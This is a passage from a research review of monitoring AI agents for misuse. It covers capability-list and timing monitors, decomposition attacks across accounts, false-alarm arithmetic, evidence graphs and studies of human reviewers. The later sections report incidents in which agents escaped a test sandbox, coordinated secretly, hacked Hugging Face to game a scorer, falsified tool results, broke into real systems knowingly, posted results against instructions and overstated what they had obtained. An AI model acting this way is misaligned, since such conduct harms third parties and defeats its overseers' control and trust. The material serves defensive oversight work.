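Magnet stores a list of capabilities instead. Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it requires. After every session, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and records which components the user obtained, as a row v of ones and zeros. The software combines the rows with a logical OR:

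V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Suppose an attack has three components. If a user's three sessions give (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), combining them with OR makes V (1, 1, 0), so the user has two of the three components. Magnet flags the user when the fraction of components found passes an adjustable threshold. Unlike a running summary, V cannot lose an entry when the software updates it, because OR never turns a one back into a zero. V can still miss a component if the model fails to recognise it.

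Isak and Dressman tested three monitors on 336 simulated histories. They report precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most relevant messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision here can be calculated from its recall and F1. Most of the gain came from having any memory of other sessions. Magnet's recall was three points higher than that of the 20 stored messages, a difference of about five histories if half of the histories were harmful. The test is therefore weak evidence that a list of capabilities works better than stored messages.

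The test also covered only two kinds of attack, phishing and a simple incendiary device, and experts had listed the components of both. Magnet can flag only attacks that someone has broken down in advance, whereas Anthropic's account summaries allow open-ended flags. Isak and Dressman also assume that the user has only one account. They suggest future work could link accounts by payment method, device or IP address.

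### When a flag comes at the right time

Pramod and colleagues study the timing of flags, which a list of flagged users doesn't show. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic trajectories. In some, a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests within a single conversation. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it opens. Each harmful trajectory has a "harm window", which begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A flag before the window may interrupt harmless work, and a flag after it is too late to prevent the harm.

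The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, most configurations using the model Gemma 4 caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks. But the best one placed its first flag inside the harm window in only 49.5% of those trajectories. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. This monitor used one model call to quote relevant passages and another to score the quotations, much like the writers and readers that Yang and colleagues tested on long logs.

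Even the 49.5% figure is somewhat high, because the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The position of the window is also uncertain, because models marked where it began. In a check on 40 trajectories, two models chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time.

These results complicate the finding that the online monitor detected attacks 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues count a monitor as successful if it refuses the first request of a harmful campaign, while Pramod and colleagues would give no credit for a flag on a harmless first step. Stopping a campaign at its first step prevents the most harm, but the monitor may not yet have any evidence that would justify refusing the same request from anyone else.

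Pramod and colleagues also tested the monitors on copies of harmful trajectories, changed so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A system that stores suspicious contexts might therefore build up evidence against an account from things the agent never did. Some of that evidence could be useful, since a refused request may show what the user wanted, but it should not count as a capability the user has obtained.

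### Strangers who look like one attacker

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask what a provider could achieve if its monitor interpreted every request perfectly. They distinguish the accounts that a provider can link from the people who combine the answers. The three accounts in the invoice fraud might belong to a gang, or to three strangers in the building trade. The requests, their order and the account details could be identical in both cases, with the only difference being what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

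If a gang and a group of unrelated strangers send the same requests, a monitor that reads only those requests must treat them alike. By the data-processing inequality, no summary, embedding or suspicion score computed from the requests can distinguish the two groups.

If the honest people who make these requests use established accounts and attackers use new ones, the provider can be stricter with new accounts with little effect on honest users. If honest requests also come from new accounts, the provider can stop more attacks only by refusing more honest people.

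Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. Each policy could refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits.

Two differences between the tests help reconcile this result with the online monitor's success. The harmless requests in this study were for exactly what an attacker needed, whereas most of the harmless traffic in the online monitor's test had nothing to do with hacking. Brown and colleagues also accepted more false alarms, between 1.47% and 4.30% of harmless conversations in the settings described above. The online monitor can work when attackers' requests resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, but it has little basis for telling attackers apart when honest users want the same things.

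A wrong link between sessions could do harm if, for example, a class of students worked on the same security exercise. Their requests would be similar enough to share a cluster, and many would look mildly suspicious. The second model would then find the same technique in 30 different sessions, which counts as strong evidence of misuse under its prompt. To prevent this, the prompt includes an instruction not to refuse merely because someone mentions a hacking competition. It also includes a warning that the test policy can block legitimate security work.

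Linking by account can go wrong as well, because several people may share one. Suppose an attack has three components, each with honest uses, and an ordinary employee has a 5% chance of obtaining any given component in a month. The chance that one employee obtains all three in that month is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If 40 employees share an account, the chance that the account obtains all three is

(1 − 0.95⁴⁰)³ ≈ 0.66

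A capability list would show the full set for about two-thirds of such accounts after one month, even though nobody had planned an attack. The same formula gives the chance of a full set for one honest employee after 40 months, because Magnet never removes entries from its list. A provider could reduce these errors by letting entries expire or by separating the users behind a business account, but Isak and Dressman did not test either method.

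### The price of better links

Identifying users more reliably would reduce both missed attacks and wrong links between accounts. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that providers might adopt identity or payment checks like those banks use. Sun and colleagues also mention making new accounts costly and controlling how people can use the answers. Stricter identification reduces access and privacy, presumably most for people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

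Keeping evidence also affects privacy, even when every link is correct. The online monitor stores text from any user whose request looked mildly suspicious, and most of those users will be innocent. It may then show that text to a model alongside text from strangers. It could not store text from zero-retention customers. Magnet's list exposes less because it contains no original text, but an entry recording that someone obtained a weapon component is still sensitive. A person would also need the original session to check whether the entry was fair.

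Deleting evidence sooner would protect users and reduce false alarms from old, ambiguous requests, but it would also shorten the period over which a monitor can connect events. If evidence were deleted after 30 days, a monitor would have lost the first half of a two-month project by the end of it.

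## From a flagged summary back to the evidence

A provider has to check a flagged usage summary against the raw record before it warns or bans anyone. Software first ranks the flagged summaries so that reviewers can start with the most serious ones. A reviewer reads a summary, then opens the interactions it cites and, as in Anthropic's routine, a random sample of the account's other interactions. If the case is still unclear, the reviewer reads more of the raw record. The reviewer can then dismiss the flag, warn the customer or close the account.

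### False alarms when harm is rare

Ranking is necessary because most flags are false when harm is rare. Suppose a provider has reports on 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall. The monitor flags 90 harmful accounts, and its false-positive rate determines how many harmless ones it also flags.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reading time at ten minutes a report |
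|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 182 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 32 hours |

If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of accounts that are harmful, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Better recall barely improves precision. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that caught all 100 harmful accounts would still have a precision of 1%. For half its flags to be correct, the monitor in the table could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless accounts.

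If the queue is long, raw records may also be deleted before reviewers reach them. A team that reviews 200 flags a day would need about 50 days for the 10,089 in the first row. If the provider deletes raw records after 30 days, with no exception for flagged accounts, the evidence for more than 4,000 of those flags will be gone before anyone reviews them.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how much test results can overstate a monitor's accuracy. Their monitor looks for failed runs rather than misuse, specifically runs where a customer-service agent replies politely and produces no error but leaves its task unfinished. It measures how much each run differs from runs known to have succeeded, using the agent's internal activations, the text of the run and any tool errors. In one test set, about 98% of the monitor's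 flags were correct, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so flagging every run would have been correct about 87% of the time.

Few real services fail that often. With the same recall (63%) and false-positive rate (10%), precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to only 38% and 10%. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it, and that staff should set the threshold by how many alerts they can handle. If misuse occurred in one account in 10,000, a monitor with the original error rates would have a precision of about 0.06%.

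A second check can shorten the queue. Suppose another model rereads the flagged accounts in the first row of the table, upholds 95% of the true flags and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 86 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so precision would rise from 0.9% to 46%. This works only if the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which it probably will if both read the same misleading summary. The second model should therefore read the raw record.

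### What citations can correct

Suppose a usage summary says that a customer emailed false bank details to a supplier's clients, and cites interaction 41. The reviewer opens interaction 41 and finds within a minute or two that the accusation is false, because the customer had only asked how such frauds work.

Suppose another customer did send such an email, in interaction 212, but the summary describes the account as ordinary business correspondence and cites interactions 3, 60 and 118. All three citations are accurate, but none leads to interaction 212. In practice, no reviewer would see the summary, because a monitor that read it would have nothing to flag.

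Omissions can also make an innocent customer look guilty. In a third account, interaction 41 contains an email announcing new bank details, but interaction 40 contains the supplier's letter confirming them. If the summary cites the email and omits the letter, the email will seem to support the accusation. Reviewers therefore need to read the interactions around a cited passage as well as the passage.

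Tests of whether a monitor cites the right passage can be misleading too. Naagarajan and Streif tested methods for identifying the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, beating every method tested. The rule did well because of how the failures were labelled. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of one agent's 596 failures. For the others, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which was usually at the end. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance. A monitor that tends to cite the end of a run could therefore score well without finding the evidence.

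Anyone testing a summary-based monitor should also check that its flags do better than a simple count of steps or words. The number of steps alone separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for the agent's internal activations.

### Estimating harm in unflagged accounts

To find out how much harm a monitor misses, somebody has to read accounts that it did not flag. If a share p of these accounts is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

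(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n randomly sampled accounts contain no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/n. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, 989,911 accounts remain unflagged. The table shows what we could conclude from a sample of them that contained no harm, if reviewers had confirmed all 90 true flags.

| Unflagged accounts read, with no harm found | Upper bound on harmful share | Harmful accounts that could remain | Lowest recall consistent with the result |
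|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,899 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 48% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

So a clean sample of 300 accounts is compatible with a monitor that misses 99% of the harm. To demonstrate 90% recall this way, staff would have to review 300,000 accounts, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. Almost all the people whose conversations they read would be innocent. The monitor in the example misses 10 accounts, so a sample that large would probably include about three of them. The provider could then estimate the total directly, though with a wide margin of error.

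The rule also holds only if readers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they recognise it in only half of the harmful accounts, the bound doubles to 6/n. They also have to read raw records, because a summary may omit the harm.

Targeted searches find missed cases with less reading than random sampling. Suppose 5 of the 10 missed accounts are among the 10,000 unflagged accounts with the highest suspicion scores. Staff who read those 10,000 could find all five, while a random sample of the same size would contain a missed account only about one time in ten. But a provider still needs a random sample to estimate how many missed accounts are among the other 979,911.

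By the same rule, if a monitor flags all 300 planted harmful accounts, its miss rate for accounts of that kind is probably below 1%. That is a much stronger result than finding no harm in a sample of 300 real accounts, but it covers only the harms that staff thought to plant.

### Evidence attached to every action

Reviewers can check a claim faster if the monitor's input keeps each action next to its source. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such an input, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. Software builds the graph by fixed rules, without a language model.

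The software first cuts a trajectory into evidence units. Each paragraph of the agent's replies is one unit, and so is each tool call with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, its position and an identifier. It then groups units into "behaviours", each consisting of a user's demand, the agent's actions and its response. Finally, the software groups behaviours by task and links tasks that refer to one another.

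Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up old sessions but keep the saved data. The agent deletes the data in unit 57 and reports a successful clean-up in unit 58. The graph shows the request, the deletion and the report together, even if other work came between them in the log. The monitor must describe the decision the user most needs to confirm and cite one or two units as evidence. A reviewer can open unit 57 and read the original command.

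The monitor still receives the original text of the units, so the graph reorganises a trajectory more than it condenses it. This avoids many of the omissions of a written summary but saves much less reading. For software projects, which can be larger, the graph also links pieces of code that call one another or pass data to one another. The monitor first chooses which files to inspect, so it could miss evidence in the others.

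The researchers tested the graph on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three parts of 100 examples each. The benchmark covers decisions in software projects that a user would want to check, and does not cover misuse.

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted rules from a project's requirements. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text does not specify.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each project in ways that the existing tests did not detect. The monitor has to find the changes.
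- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision.

They compared the graph with direct access to the original material and, in the first two parts, with RepoGraph, an existing tool that retrieves related code. The table shows how well monitors located the evidence, averaged over eight models. Each row uses a different measure from 0 to 1, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

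| Part of the benchmark | Original material | RepoGraph | Behaviour graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.389 | 0.334 | 0.484 |
| SilentSwap | 0.405 | 0.377 | 0.558 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.505 | Not tested | 0.564 |

On these measures, all eight models did better with the graph than with the original material in all three parts. The gains in understanding were less consistent. Some models located the changed code better but explained the change no better, or slightly worse.

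The FeedbackTrace figures are the easiest to interpret because they give the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one unit from the reference evidence. Even with the graph, monitors cited none in about 44% of sessions. Some of their citations in those sessions may still have been useful, but many would have sent a reviewer to the wrong place. For three models that the researchers examined more closely, the share of sessions with a correct citation when using the original log fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. The graph raised the share in the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

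In those tests, the researchers told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, they mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no alert.

| Monitor | Recall, original log | Recall, graph | False-positive rate, original log | False-positive rate, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

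GLM-5.3 improved most, but its false alarms would still overwhelm reviewers if such decisions were rare. If they occurred in 1% of sessions, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

The researchers also built the graph into a review procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before reporting a result, the agent must inspect code and execution records instead of relying on summaries or successful commands alone. In one of five trial tasks, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused a stored response. With the procedure, Codex told the user that nobody had verified the live connection. Without it, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. Each task ran only once under each condition, so the results are examples and don't show how often the procedure works.

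Quoting the evidence is a simpler way to keep it attached to a summary. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) describes a tool that marks passages in a trajectory, labels each with a type of action and summarises each stage of the work. Users can inspect the summaries and the labelled passages together, which helps them check what the tool marked. They would have to return to the full trajectory to find what it left unmarked.

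### A judge that reads the raw trajectory with a guide

The ledger readers judged from the condensed text alone. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge the raw trajectory and uses a condensed version only as a guide.

A compressor model C reads the trajectory x and produces a guide, S = C(x), made up of 16 lists of numbers rather than sentences. A reader model R takes the trajectory and the guide and returns the probability that the trajectory is unsafe, p = R(x, S). The researchers trained the two models together on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, so the compressor learned to keep whatever helped the reader classify them.

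*TRACE* compares its method with three trained or specialised ones. The first is the same underlying model, fine-tuned to classify trajectories. The second, AgentAuditor, looks up safety guidelines while it judges. The third, MAGE, keeps a written memory of about 512 tokens and updates it at each step, much like a running summary. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
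|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentAuditor | 80.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |

*TRACE* had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks with each of the four models in the main experiment. Its lead was large on ASSEBench, whose agent records include many ambiguous risks. With Qwen3-8B, its lead on the other two benchmarks was about a percentage point. In an additional test with a smaller model, *TRACE* scored 86.1% on R-Judge, while the fine-tuned version of that model scored 93.1%.

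When the researchers removed the guide, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. That drop shows that the guide mattered, but not how much the raw trajectory contributed. The combination is still interesting because adding the full log to a ledger had made an untrained reader less accurate. Training the guide and the reader together may have taught the reader to use both the guide and the trajectory.

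These benchmarks provide little evidence about very long trajectories. The average R-Judge record has only two or three turns. In a separate test, when the text was lengthened to more than 8,000 words, the safety rate, that benchmark's measure of success, fell from about 79% to 76% for *TRACE* and from 78% to 55% for MAGE. But the test placed the most relevant paragraphs first, whereas the evidence in a real log could be anywhere. Many agent logs are also several times longer.

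*TRACE* also does little to help a human reviewer return to the evidence. People cannot interpret its 16 lists of numbers, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this can make auditing harder. A provider could use *TRACE* to decide which trajectories to review, but would need another tool to find the relevant passages. The method also does not save the computation that summaries were meant to save, because the reader processes the whole trajectory each time.

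### How people check an agent's work

A reviewer who has the raw record may still trust the summary too much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of how users check a web-browsing agent. The existing interface showed the agent's steps, with screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps.

In the first study, participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices. Of 31 attempts that finished without technical trouble, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, according to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

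The second study tested three shorter presentations of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process, and the most with a list comparing the task's requirements with what the agent did. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A usage summary that gives a coherent account of a customer's project could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

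For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. With the new interface, participants found errors faster than with the old one (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but they are still a reason for providers introducing summaries to measure reviewers' accuracy as well as their speed.

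*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs had a defect that caused a visible failure, and others had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread the evidence they had. An omission from a summary is similarly hard to notice, since the remaining text can be fluent and correct.

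A reviewer could treat a summary as already verified because it has citations, and never open them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Review software could require the reviewer to open the cited passages before recording a decision, though this would not guarantee careful reading.

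Neither the three user studies nor the coding experiment involved safety staff looking for misuse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings has only begun. Professional reviewers may be more sceptical than people who want an agent's work finished. But a reviewer whose last hundred flags were all false may dismiss the next one without opening the record.

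A provider could measure both kinds of error by placing test cases in the review queue. Some would be harmful accounts with accurate summaries, and others would be harmless accounts with summaries that falsely accuse them. The provider would count how often reviewers dismiss the harmful cases and how often they uphold the false accusations. It could also add harmful accounts whose summaries leave out the harm, and count how often reviewers find it in the raw record.

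## How agent logs were read after real incidents

Published accounts of four incidents from 2025 and 2026 describe how investigators read the raw record afterwards, but most give few details of their methods.

### The four incidents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had Claude Code do 80% to 90% of the practical work in attacks on roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. The group's software divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

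In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own report that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

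OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online.

The fourth case concerns a model that can work alone for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions during internal use. In one test, it published its results on GitHub despite instructions to post them only on Slack. OpenAI paused access and built a new monitor.

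| Incident | Material examined | First alarm | Time from act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | No figure given | The sustained nature of the attack | Not stated |
| Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files (Wijk and colleagues); millions of agent runs (OpenAI) | Security alerts about network and account activity | Nine days from the first breach to the link with OpenAI's agents |
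| Anthropic's tests | 141,006 runs | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest incident |
| Long-running model | No figure given | Monitoring of internal use, with no details | Not stated |

### Alarms that came from outside the transcripts

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic brought down the storage service that hosted the board, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day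 and breached Hugging Face on 11 July.

The two companies' investigations were linked by credentials found in stored files, again not by a transcript. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, another security alert led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored outside the company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.

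Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. Better summaries might have helped those leaders, but responders identified the board on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, so detection alone would not have prevented it.

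OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding, and less in research tests such as ExploitGym. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this assessment with hindsight and gives no false-positive rate. That rate matters more under its new rules, because staff are expected to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

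Nothing raised an alarm in Anthropic's tests. The earliest incident dates from April, and the evidence had been in the raw record for about three months when it was found. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

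### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

Wijk and colleagues give the fullest account of how they read the logs. They spent six days at OpenAI, and most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, the set contained 3.9 billion tokens, which would take one person nearly a century to read full-time.

They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents, many of which managed sub-agents, classified messages, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, while Clio processes a short chat for a fraction of a cent.

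According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators reduced to a 91-page report. This was effectively hierarchical summarisation, though its purpose was to explain an incident that was already known.

The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could find. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by searching for the name of the message board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set contained only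 a little over 90% of that activity.

The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third mistake is more relevant to monitoring. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the attacking agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

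Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A summary can therefore include the relevant action and still mislead readers about how serious it was. A second opinion from the same model may not correct this. Changing the prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

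People checked some of the work by hand, but single messages and excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so the investigators had to accept much of the analysis on trust. They found no example of deliberate deception by the analysis agents but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say the agents did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that many already believed their own tasks were impossible.

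The reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found and posted on the board on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Neither report explains the difference, and the outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Two teams with access to the raw record disagreed about a motive and a number, so a single usage summary should not be taken as settling either.

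The outside investigation left other questions open. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern of misbehaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool results on a small scale, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed other falsification.

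### What the companies do not say about their methods

Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Reading 141,006 runs at five minutes each would take about 11,750 hours, so software must have done most of the sorting. Anthropic does not say how many runs people read, or whether the software searched for keywords, classified the runs or summarised them.

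The three incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500, and a search for anything that rare would normally produce many false alarms. But Anthropic knew to look for runs in which Claude had reached the internet, and a fairly simple search of the logs might have found them. The speed of the review is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the company would find a kind of harm it had not thought of. Anthropic does not estimate how many incidents the review might have missed, and in late July it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

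Anthropic's investigators spent ten days establishing the extent of GTG-1002's campaign, and banned accounts as they identified them. They used Claude extensively to analyse what the company calls "enormous amounts of data". Anthropic does not say how Claude analysed the logs, such as by summarising or classifying them, or what people read themselves. The company could examine only the group's use of Claude, so it had no direct view of the software that coordinated the sessions.

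After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI examined the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of runs, and used the results to chart how certain kinds of misbehaviour had increased during training. It says only that it used its "latest research techniques", and does not say how many runs people checked.

The company says its earlier safeguards checked one action at a time, so a series of individually acceptable actions could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Its new monitor for the long-running model follows the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects that the model is overstepping a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

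OpenAI does not say whether the monitor reads the raw trajectory or a condensed version. An earlier monitor read the complete record of each session of OpenAI's internal agents, including their reasoning and tool results, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. Reading the complete record may be impossible for a task that lasts several days, because it could exceed the monitor's context window.

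OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI does not report the number of cases, the recall or the false-positive rate. The model did not necessarily repeat its original behaviour in each replay. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a problem.

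### Facts that would have made the incidents visible

None of the organisations reports testing whether a summary would have revealed its incident, so what follows is inference from their accounts. The summaries in the table are invented, and each could be accurate but incomplete.

| Incident | A summary that hides the problem | The missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude tested the security of a company's network | Whether the network's owner had agreed |
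| Hugging Face | The agent used the package store while working on its task | It exchanged messages there with other agents |
| Anthropic's tests | Claude broke into the target's server and retrieved login details | The server belonged to a real company |
| Long-running model | The model finished its experiment and posted the results | The instructions allowed it to post only on Slack |

Naming the target in a summary would not always be enough to identify a break-in. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. A summary that gave only the name would have been correct for both an ordinary run and a break-in, so it would also have needed the address that Claude attacked.

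The agent's reasoning can matter as much as its actions. In all four runs that affected this company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. A ledger compiled only from tool calls would omit that recognition, and a reader could mistake a knowing intrusion for an accident.

The reasoning could also have given an early warning in the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A summary could have recorded that an agent considered its task impossible and kept working.

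Summaries should also include failed attempts. The actions that the long-running model's monitor missed included a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a shared machine. The command timed out before it took effect. An interaction summary that listed only real-world outcomes would omit this attempt, even though it shows what the model was prepared to do.

During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained credentials, but the credentials did not work. It also sometimes presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator who relied on these claims could overestimate the damage, so a summary should keep each claim beside the tool result that supports or contradicts it.

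Anthropic inferred from the volume and speed of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, that Claude was working largely without human direction. A summary of a single request would not show either, but software could calculate both from the time of each request and add them to the usage summary without using a model.

These facts are easy to choose after an incident. Once investigators knew the name of the Hugging Face attackers' message board, a plain text search found nearly all the agents that had used it. In June, there would have been no reason for a summariser to treat a package store as a place where agents exchanged messages. It would have recorded those messages only if it had been instructed to report every exchange with another agent, whatever the channel.
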